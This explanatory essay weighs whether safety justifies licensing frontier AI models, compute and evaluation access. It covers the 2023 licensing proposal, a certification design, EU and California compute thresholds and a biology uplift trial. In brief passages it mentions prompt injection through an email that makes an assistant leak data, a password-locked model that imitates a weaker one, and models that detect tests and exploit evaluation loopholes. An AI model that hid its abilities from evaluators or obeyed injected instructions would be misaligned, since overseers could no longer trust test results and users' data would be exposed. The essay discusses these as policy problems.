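# Can safety justify licensing access to frontier AI evaluation and large-scale compute?

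## What licensing and restricted access mean, and what a safety reason must show

Frontier AI licensing is regulation that requires a company or person to get official permission before training, testing, selling or using the most capable AI models. Under restricted access, a broader practice, a government or company lets only approved people use such models or the computing power behind them. The usual reason is safety. A model that can find flaws in software could help an attacker as well as a defender, and those who favour restrictions want somebody to check it before it spreads. Opponents reply that restrictions also shut out researchers, small firms and ordinary users, often because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

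On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for every customer. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials appear to have been alarmed by a jailbreak (a method of getting a model past its own safeguards) that they believed could give people without approval access to Fable's hacking abilities. Commerce later withdrew the requirement, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

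### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though no test settles exactly where the frontier begins. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes frontier AI only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Legislators need something measurable, and some have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties begin. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets it at 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

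An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a practice computer network. In red-teaming, people try to make the model or its safeguards fail. An external evaluator is a tester who does not work for the developer.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. Filters and monitoring work only while whoever controls the computers running the model keeps them on. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), run the model privately without them, and train the refusals away. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer cannot take back copies of the weights and, by default, does not see what people do with them.

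### What governments and companies restrict

A restriction can apply to training a model, buying or renting compute, testing a model, or using one. An argument for restricting one of these does not automatically justify restricting the others.

A rule on training applies before there is a model to test, so the authority must judge the danger from the size of the training run, the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models. Only a state can impose such a rule on a whole industry, though a company can limit its own training.

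Rules on compute apply even earlier and are less targeted, because harmless projects use the same chips. Governments impose them mostly through export law. The United States, for example, requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to China. Cloud companies can also choose to refuse customers.

Companies mostly control testing. A developer decides through its terms of service what outsiders may try, and it chooses which external evaluators get deeper access. Tests supply much of the evidence for every other restriction, so if outsiders cannot test a model, the public has to take the word of the developer or the government that it is dangerous or safe.

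Both companies and states can restrict who uses a model. In a restricted release, a company makes a model available only to approved users. A state can require this with or without a licensing statute. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access to that model customer by customer. Restrictions on use also affect testing. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of safety and security research require access to model weights, and that the safeguards on closed models can make some research impossible.

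The Institute for Law & AI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* divides the field into hardware, model creation and model dissemination. It concludes that a comprehensive US regime for tracking and licensing all three would almost certainly need new legislation.

### From disclosure to ban

Legal tools differ in how much they leave to the developer. From light to heavy they run as follows.

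| Tool | What the developer must do | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information, such as test results or a safety plan | No |
| Notification | Tell the authority about an event, such as a large training run or an accident | No |
| Registration | Enter its name and details on an official list | Only if the entry is incomplete or false |
| Licence | Obtain permission before starting or continuing | Yes, and it can attach conditions |
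| Ban | Stop, or never start | There is nothing to apply for |

California's law stays near the top of the table. Developers above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used notification, directing the Commerce Department to require developers of certain powerful models to report on their training, security and red-teaming results. Neither measure gave officials the power to block a model.

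That power separates a licence from everything above it, and it matters more than what the document is called. A licence requirement works as a ban if the holder cannot separate permitted customers from forbidden ones, as happened with Fable 5. A White House request can work as a licence if no company dares to refuse it.

Companies have private versions of most of these tools. They publish test results, check the identity of customers and approve or reject applicants. A company's rejection may affect a researcher in the same way as a state's refusal to grant a licence, but the remedies differ. Constitutional rights and administrative law bind the state, and a court can review an agency's decision. A researcher rejected by a company usually has little recourse beyond the contract and any internal appeal the company offers.

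### Five questions for any restriction

1. What harm does the restriction aim to prevent? "Safety" or "national security" is too broad to test. A usable answer names who would do what to whom, and how the model would help.
2. What evidence supports the claim? It may be an argument about future models, a test score, an incident, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.
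3. What marginal risk is at stake, that is, how much danger does this model or activity add to what existing tools already make possible?
4. Would a lighter measure do? If stronger filters or a report to an agency would prevent nearly as much harm, the case for a licence has to rest on the remainder.
5. Who can check or appeal the decision? A secret test result may be correct, but neither the developer nor the public can find out whether it is.

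Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. This does not make that result evidence of danger, and a regulator who treated it that way could justify any restriction.

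### Marginal risk

The third question comes from the dispute over open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues noticed that the two sides were often measuring different things. One study would show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, a critic would answer that the same information is on the internet, and both could be right. The researchers proposed asking instead how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search.

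Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The remaining steps are to present evidence that open models add to that risk, assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish a higher marginal risk on its own.

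The researchers reached different answers in two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person on a laptop, and victims had already suffered. Even so, they thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the models, and recommended action against specially tailored versions and against the distribution of the images. A high marginal risk therefore does not by itself show that restricting the model is the right remedy.

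These judgements were made in early 2024, and the one on software flaws is now out of date. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting more evidence of malicious actors using AI in real cyberattacks. The framework allows for such changes because it bases each judgement on the capabilities and defences of the time. As its designers say, it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk or cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

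The more serious difficulty is the choice of baseline. Suppose each new model adds 10 percent to the risk that its predecessor posed. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of this accumulation, though it also held that attention to marginal risk keeps interventions proportional. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "bad risk management policy" for a developer to justify each open-weight release by comparison with its own previous one.

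Developers do not share a baseline for judging relative risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found them using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own last model and competitors' models. Older safety-critical industries often set an absolute limit instead. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet calculate such a number for an AI model with comparable confidence, which is one reason developers use relative measures. Yet most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

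A sensible compromise is to use two baselines. One is what is available today, to show what this restriction would achieve, and the other is what was available on a fixed earlier date, to show whether the total risk is gradually rising.

### How much justification is enough

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about a restriction, because they apply different standards of justification.

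Cost-benefit analysis favours a measure if its total expected gains exceed its total expected losses. The method is transparent when the numbers exist, but often they do not, even in ordinary regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites a White House count in which 36.7 percent of 30 major rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits". Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to frontier AI, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify.

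Under proportionality, a test common in European law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive. A measure fails the necessity step, which is the legal form of the fourth question above, if a milder one would work as well.

Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test that US courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, and any doubt counts against the state. A narrowly tailored law restricts no more than its purpose requires.

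Supporters of the precautionary principle hold that when a harm could be severe or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. But restrictions carry risks too. Withholding a model that finds software flaws may leave hospitals with flaws they could have repaired. To be consistent, supporters of precaution must consider that risk as well.

The problem behind these standards is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Those who demand a specific, demonstrated danger worry more about the first mistake, and those who think waiting is itself dangerous worry more about the second.

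### The break-even rule

Four quantities make the disagreement more precise. Let H be the size of the harm if it happens, in money or lives, and p the probability that it happens within a given period if nobody does anything about it. Let r be the share of the expected harm that the restriction removes beyond what the next-best measure removes. If better filters would prevent 50 percent of the expected harm and a licence would prevent 70 percent, r is 0.2. Let C be the extra cost of the restriction over the next-best measure, in the same units as H and over the same period, including the benefits people lose when they cannot use the model.

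The expected gain from the restriction is p × r × H. The restriction pays if this exceeds C, which gives:

p > C / (rH)

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $1 billion, H is $100 billion and r is 0.2. The restriction is then worth more than it costs if the probability of the harm exceeds 5 percent. If a rival model with similar abilities is freely available and r falls to 0.02, the break-even probability rises to 50 percent. At r = 0.01 it reaches 100 percent, so even certain harm would not make the restriction worth more than it costs. But if H is $10 trillion, the scale of a global catastrophe, the break-even probability is only 0.5 percent even with r at 0.02.

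The rule's main weakness is that the size of H can settle the matter almost alone. Anyone who may assume an unlimited harm can justify any restriction, even if the harm's probability is tiny. The remedy is to ask for evidence on each quantity separately, especially r, which usually gets too little attention. It differs between attackers, since a well-funded state may have a substitute within weeks, while an amateur may have none. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that a release decision list the affected groups, estimate each group's chance of access with and without the restriction, name the time horizon and say what would reopen the question. A regulator could apply the same requirements to its own decisions.

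The rule also does not account for who pays. It treats a $1 billion cost the same whether it falls on one rich developer or on thousands of researchers and small firms, and the people who bear the cost may not be the ones the restriction protects. It gives no special weight to liberty either. If a restriction prevents people from speaking, publishing or doing research, a court may require much more than evidence that the benefits exceed the costs, and many people would say it should.

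Finally, the formula omits irreversibility. A developer that keeps a model closed this month can publish the weights next month, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. A short delay is therefore worth more than the formula suggests, provided somebody uses the time to run tests or repair vulnerable software. Without such a plan, a delay brings only losses, and some of them may also be irreversible if customers and researchers move elsewhere in the meantime.

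## The 2023 proposal to license frontier AI developers

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, on how governments might regulate the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* treated a government licence as the strictest of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Some worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is relevant to the later dispute about who would gain from licensing. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer.

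Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The models in use in 2023 did not appear to them to have such abilities, but they thought regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation might. They were therefore asking for rules before anyone had demonstrated the danger.

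### Why rules on particular uses might not be enough

Many AI rules apply to a particular use, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues argue that such rules will miss some of the most severe risks, because nobody can fully predict what a frontier model can do, developers cannot reliably prevent its misuse, and its abilities spread quickly.

"Frontier AI Regulation" notes that a model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more data and compute, while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but users do discover abilities and faults after release. They found that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and years after GPT-3's release, one user found a string of letters that made it malfunction. An authority that supervises only hospitals and power companies would not see a dangerous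 ability that an ordinary customer discovers.

Misuse is hard to prevent because users keep finding jailbreaks and attackers can hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an email might look harmless to a user but contain text that makes their AI assistant send out their data. Developers often cannot see the context that makes a request harmful, and the same writing skill can produce a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

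The argument about spread starts from costs. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Competitors also reproduce results. An open version of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, appeared about two years after the original. Thieves may also steal a model before its release.

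These arguments do not support a licence equally well. If abilities are unpredictable, the law should require tests, but it can do that without requiring a licence. If safeguards keep failing, someone has to monitor the model after release, which a permit issued on release day does not ensure. The speed at which models spread is the best reason for requiring permission beforehand, because a fine cannot recover weights that people have already copied.

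### Deployment licences and development licences

Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways to enforce safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, a supervisory authority could fine violators and publicize their violations, or the state could require a licence. They expect voluntary measures to be insufficient. The other two differ mainly in timing, since a supervisor acts after a violation and a licensing authority acts before the activity starts.

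A deployment licence would permit a developer to release a model widely once it had shown that the model met the standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would permit a developer to train a model. The proposal gives several reasons for licensing development as well: a model can leak or be stolen before release, companies try out models internally and on paid testers, and some models may never be released to the public. To obtain a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

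Some other fields already require permission at the development stage. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who possess certain highly dangerous pathogens or toxins must register and accept inspections. But in these cases the authority knows what the dangerous object is. A development licence for AI concerns a model that does not yet exist, so the evidence for refusing the licence will nearly always be weaker than the evidence for refusing to allow a finished model's release.

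According to the paper, licensing of either kind "is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. Licensing the systems of 2023 might have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risk.

The condition requires evidence of a *potential* for harm, which is less demanding than it first appears. Such evidence must go beyond speculation but can fall well short of the specific, demonstrated danger that many critics want, and the proposal does not specify how much would suffice. The part about other approaches is stricter. It is equivalent to the necessity step of a proportionality test, and a government that had never tried mandatory testing with fines would struggle to satisfy it. The proposal also counts an ability as dangerous only if it adds significant marginal risk.

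The proposal sketches rules for releasing models. If a model poses severe risks that its developer cannot reduce with enough confidence, the developer should not release it. If tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the proposal suggests limiting transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and monitoring the model closely for perhaps 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerges by then, the model could move to the lowest risk category. In that case, uncertainty would justify a temporary and partial restriction, which is easier to defend than an outright refusal.

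"Frontier AI Regulation" also warned that early rules could lock in poor tests and that heavy ones could burden the research that makes models safer. It proposed that governments start with standards and better information, and reserve licensing for conditions that, in its view, had not yet arisen.

### Support in Washington

On September 7, 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for a law under which an independent oversight body would license AI developers. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and incidents.

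The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, and it also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It would therefore have required licenses for systems for which Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be too burdensome. Congress has not enacted the framework.

Prominent people in the industry supported the general idea. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing regime, lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among public supporters of approval before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that his company favoured risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime covering both models and the compute behind them.

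These companies' statements from 2023 are poor evidence of what they want in late 2026, when they have much more to lose from being refused a licence. Among campaigners, ControlAI advocates tiered licensing, in which duties grow with the power of the system.

### How a licence would work

*Certified Safe* models its proposal on aviation. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements and a plan for testing whether the aircraft meets them. A hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" would have the same role for AI.

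1. **Application.** The developer tells the agency how much compute it plans to use. Above 10^26 operations, a filter that catches the wrong models as training becomes more efficient, it must go through the whole process. The agency could also call in a smaller project with an unusual design.

2. **Approved training plan.** The developer describes the model, its data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It must also predict how capable the model will be at various checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and give a tolerance range for each prediction. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines all this. Without its authorisation, training may not begin.

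3. **Training.** The developer tests each checkpoint against its prediction. If the results fall outside the range, it must revise its forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. The board could halt a run if, for example, the model already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and still seemed likely to improve substantially. Meanwhile the agency and the developer write the list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the plan for testing them.

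4. **Tests of readiness.** The developer runs the tests, including attempts to bring out the model's worst behaviour, and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without revealing which ones it has chosen.

5. **Certification.** The agency issues a card that states where and how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. Periodic tests, incident reports and inspections follow, and the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

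The predictions in the training plan are a clever part of the design because they give the developer a reason to forecast honestly and to get better at forecasting. A developer that exaggerates its model's future abilities has to pay for security it does not need, and one that understates them risks a pause halfway through an expensive run.

The process also allows outcomes between approval and refusal. If a model fails a requirement, the developer can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. A model too risky for the public might still go to approved customers or stay inside the company. This makes a licence more proportionate than a ban, but it also gives the agency a say in who may use the model, which goes well beyond checking its safety.

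*Certified Safe* proposes starting with a single threshold, whereas ControlAI favours tiers. The report mentions a tiered system as one possible improvement, with duties ranging from simple reporting to full certification. Tiers would spare weaker models full certification, but they would also create more boundaries for developers and officials to dispute.

### The difficulty of writing the test

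An FAA rule requires an aircraft's emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which an inspector can check with a watch. No comparable rule exists for judging whether a general-purpose model would help a stranger build a weapon, and this is a more serious problem for licensing than the size of the bureaucracy.

*Certified Safe* classes both writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval would fail without significant further work on them. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reached a similar view with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). In a passage quoted in *Certified Safe*, they write that approval regulation belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". The FDA can draw on a century of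 experience with drugs and on trials with thousands of patients, whereas an AI agency would have a few years of experience with products that keep changing.

Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, identify the same gap from the legal side. An agency that grants and revokes licences needs criteria, often before it has seen the cases they will cover. *Certified Safe* replies that early requirements could state broad principles, which the agency could make precise as it learned. That is reasonable for a regulator that only gives advice. If the agency can also refuse permission, vague principles mean that developers cannot know in advance what they must prove and courts have little to review.

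Bad tests also invite cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and regulators learned the full truth only when an employee defied instructions and told them. *Certified Safe* describes a similar deception in AI, a "password-locked" model that imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password. Even if the developer is honest, a model that can distinguish tests from real use may pass a test it should fail.

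Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies have good reason to behave well with their regulator because they depend on it for frequent new approvals. Frontier developers also replace their products often, and would risk falling behind if the agency stopped trusting them. *Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing had less reason to behave well when it misled the FAA over the 737 MAX, because it rarely brings out new aircraft types. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies test more when the regulator's standard is higher than their own. Both effects are advantages over voluntary testing, but they help only if the tests measure something that matters.

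### Enforcement and falling training costs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. To catch them, a government would have to watch data centres for customers who use large amounts of compute. As training became cheaper, it would have to watch smaller customers in more countries.

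In support, they note that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million, using 384 specialised chips for 60 days. That estimate assumes a low price. At the hourly rates they quote, the chips would have cost between about $800,000 and $2.3 million, though bulk buyers usually pay less. Many organisations could have afforded even the higher figure.

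*Certified Safe* replies that frontier training is easy to detect because few data centres can do it and the spending leaves traces. Cloud companies could verify who their large customers are, as banks do, and the government could inspect the biggest sites. The report therefore considers illegal training a "shallow" challenge. A much greater concern in the report is that a developer could train a model legally and then use it secretly inside the company, or swap the certified model for another. The report recommends protection for whistleblowers.

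Both sides can be right because they are talking about different costs. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling, while the cost of reaching the frontier has been rising. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2027. A licence can therefore cover the leading developers quite well, but it cannot stop others from reaching the same ability for long.

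Narayanan and Kapoor accept that enforcement is more feasible if only the most powerful models need a licence, but they say this would gain a few years at most, and perhaps less. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball expects the cost of a given ability to fall roughly tenfold within about 12 months, as algorithms improve and compute gets cheaper. He draws a more favourable conclusion about frontier rules from this, because the frontier gives the state a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do.

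A year's delay could still prevent a good deal of harm if, for example, companies that make DNA to order used the time to improve their screening. But a licence prevents a smaller share of the harm each year as cheaper models catch up.

### Who gains from a barrier to entry

Critics of licensing often suspect that the companies asking for it want protection from competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs every developer $50 million in staff, tests and delay. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for an established company with $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a newcomer with $100 million. If the established company sees a 20 percent chance that the requirement will keep out a rival who would have cost it $500 million in profit, its expected gain is $100 million, twice what it pays for the licence.

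A company can therefore sincerely support a costly rule and still profit from it. That is a reason to discount its testimony, but the danger may still be real. The break-even comparison of costs and prevented harm should include lost competition as a cost, along with higher prices and the products that newcomers never build.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentration would also create safety risks. If thousands of applications run on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same system, they may all reject the same candidate. A handful of companies would also gain great influence over which opinions people encounter and which speech chatbots allow. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer many academics, companies and non-profit groups to build and examine the leading models. Their argument would be stronger with an estimate of how much concentration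 licensing would add, since high costs already keep most organisations from building frontier models.

They also describe lobbying for a licence as a form of regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Companies can shape a new agency's rules from the start, although they cannot strictly capture it before it exists. The agency may also depend on them later for expertise. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, and contrasts this with the more than 1,400 engineers, pilots and other specialists in the FAA's certification service. An agency can also depend on industry for money. Industry fees supply slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for the safety of medical products.

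Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this objection. They recommend independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, rotation of staff, and a waiting period before officials may work for companies they regulated. They also suggest subsidies for newcomers. These measures address improper influence better than the ordinary advantages of size. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a regulator may favour large, old producers even when it has not been captured, because companies that apply often tend to get faster decisions and face a lighter burden of proof. Guha and colleagues likewise warn that licensing may concentrate development in large organisations.

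*Certified Safe* nevertheless rates the burden on small firms as shallow, since few of them would train models above the threshold. But it also cites a projection that the abilities of a model at the threshold, which cost over $150 million to reach in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028. An agency would then have to either license small firms or stop covering those abilities. The report calls this decay of the threshold a deep challenge, and the burden on small firms cannot be shallow until someone solves it.

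### Private certification as an alternative

Ball agrees that frontier development deserves special oversight, and that free societies may limit catastrophic misuse of new technology. He doubts a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He also objects to approving individual models, because developers already update their models almost weekly and may one day have models that learn continuously. He prefers oversight of the company, including its internal practices and the models it never releases.

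Under his proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused its models. The bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. The government would supervise them, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

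How well this voluntary scheme works depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts seldom hold them responsible for their customers' crimes, the protection is worth little and few will join. If the liability is large, many will join, but some victims will lose a claim. A licence binds even the developer that cares least about safety, whereas a voluntary scheme leaves it out unless the threat of lawsuits brings it in.

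Private certification is a useful baseline for deciding whether a licence is necessary. If certification led most frontier companies to run the same tests and adopt the same security that a licence would require, a licence would add only the power to stop the remaining companies. That power might be very valuable if a single careless release could cause a catastrophe, but otherwise it might not justify the burden of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to fall short, but they were writing about voluntary schemes in general, not one that rewards companies with legal protection.

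### The biology argument after a laboratory trial

Biological weapons were a leading example in the case for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues put enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons first on their list of dangerous abilities. Their evidence in 2023 was thin. One experiment used a narrow drug-discovery system to propose more than 40,000 toxic molecules, but their definition of frontier AI excludes narrow systems. In another, researchers gave a language model control of an automated laboratory and found that in some cases it would plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Neither experiment measured whether a novice could do more with a model than without one.

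Hong and colleagues measured this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they ran a randomized trial in a physical laboratory with 153 novices, who attempted a series of tasks that together modelled producing a virus from genetic material. One group had help from AI models of the time, and the comparison group relied on the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

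The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. Four of 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion.

On individual tasks, however, the AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the other group, but even this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI help made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance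 to more than a doubling.

This is better evidence than a model's score on a biology exam because it includes the manual skill and troubleshooting an exam leaves out. It counts against the claim that a chatbot of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked, or about people with much more time. The participants also did not try to make a weapon, and a modest benefit per task could matter if a great many people tried.

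The trial does not provide the evidence of large-scale harm that the 2023 proposal required, at least for novices using those models. It also cannot show that later models are safe. Hacking has since become a stronger example than biology. The trial's results came out about six months after the laboratory work ended, so a licensing agency that relied on such biology trials would have had to rule on newer models before it knew what the older ones could do.

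## Training compute as a legal trigger in the EU and California

A regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. The European Union and California both use training compute to decide. Both impose extra duties on developers above a compute threshold, but neither requires them to obtain a licence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate a model and in serious cases seek its removal from the market, but a large training run alone is not enough to justify either step.

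### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer books chips and electricity well before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before it knows what the finished model will be able to do. Few developers use that much compute. In December 2024, "a handful of companies" made models in the EU's top category, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A university or small firm can usually tell at once that the extra duties do not apply to it.

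For an ordinary language model, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

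Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is still well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. It therefore falls into the EU's top category but outside California's law, although neither threshold measures how dangerous the model is.

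Meta published the numbers needed for this calculation, but many developers do not publish theirs, so outsiders have to guess. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including those about compute.

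### The EU's presumption and the right to rebut it

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives training compute of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language as the marks of a general-purpose model. The additional duties for systemic risk normally begin at 10^25 FLOP.

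Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to the second level if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute is only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, which also include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output.

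A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will meet it, so the duty can arise before training ends. Under Article 52, the provider may argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the classification stands.

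The provider bears a heavy burden of proof because it has to show that a risk is absent, and a test that finds no dangerous ability may have missed it. This burden would be hard to defend if a provider that failed to meet it lost the right to sell its model. It is easier to justify because failure instead brings duties to investigate and report, which most developers at this scale could afford.

Before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, it must justify the designation under Annex XIII. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that merely thinks the original decision was wrong would have to go to court.

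### The evidence needed to evaluate or withdraw a model

The Commission usually begins with a request for information. Under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline, and the company risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to assess whether the company complies with the Act, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

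To issue such a warning under Article 90, the panel needs "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must describe the facts and give its reasons. This standard is much lower than proof that the model is dangerous, which makes sense at this stage because the purpose of an evaluation is to find out whether it is.

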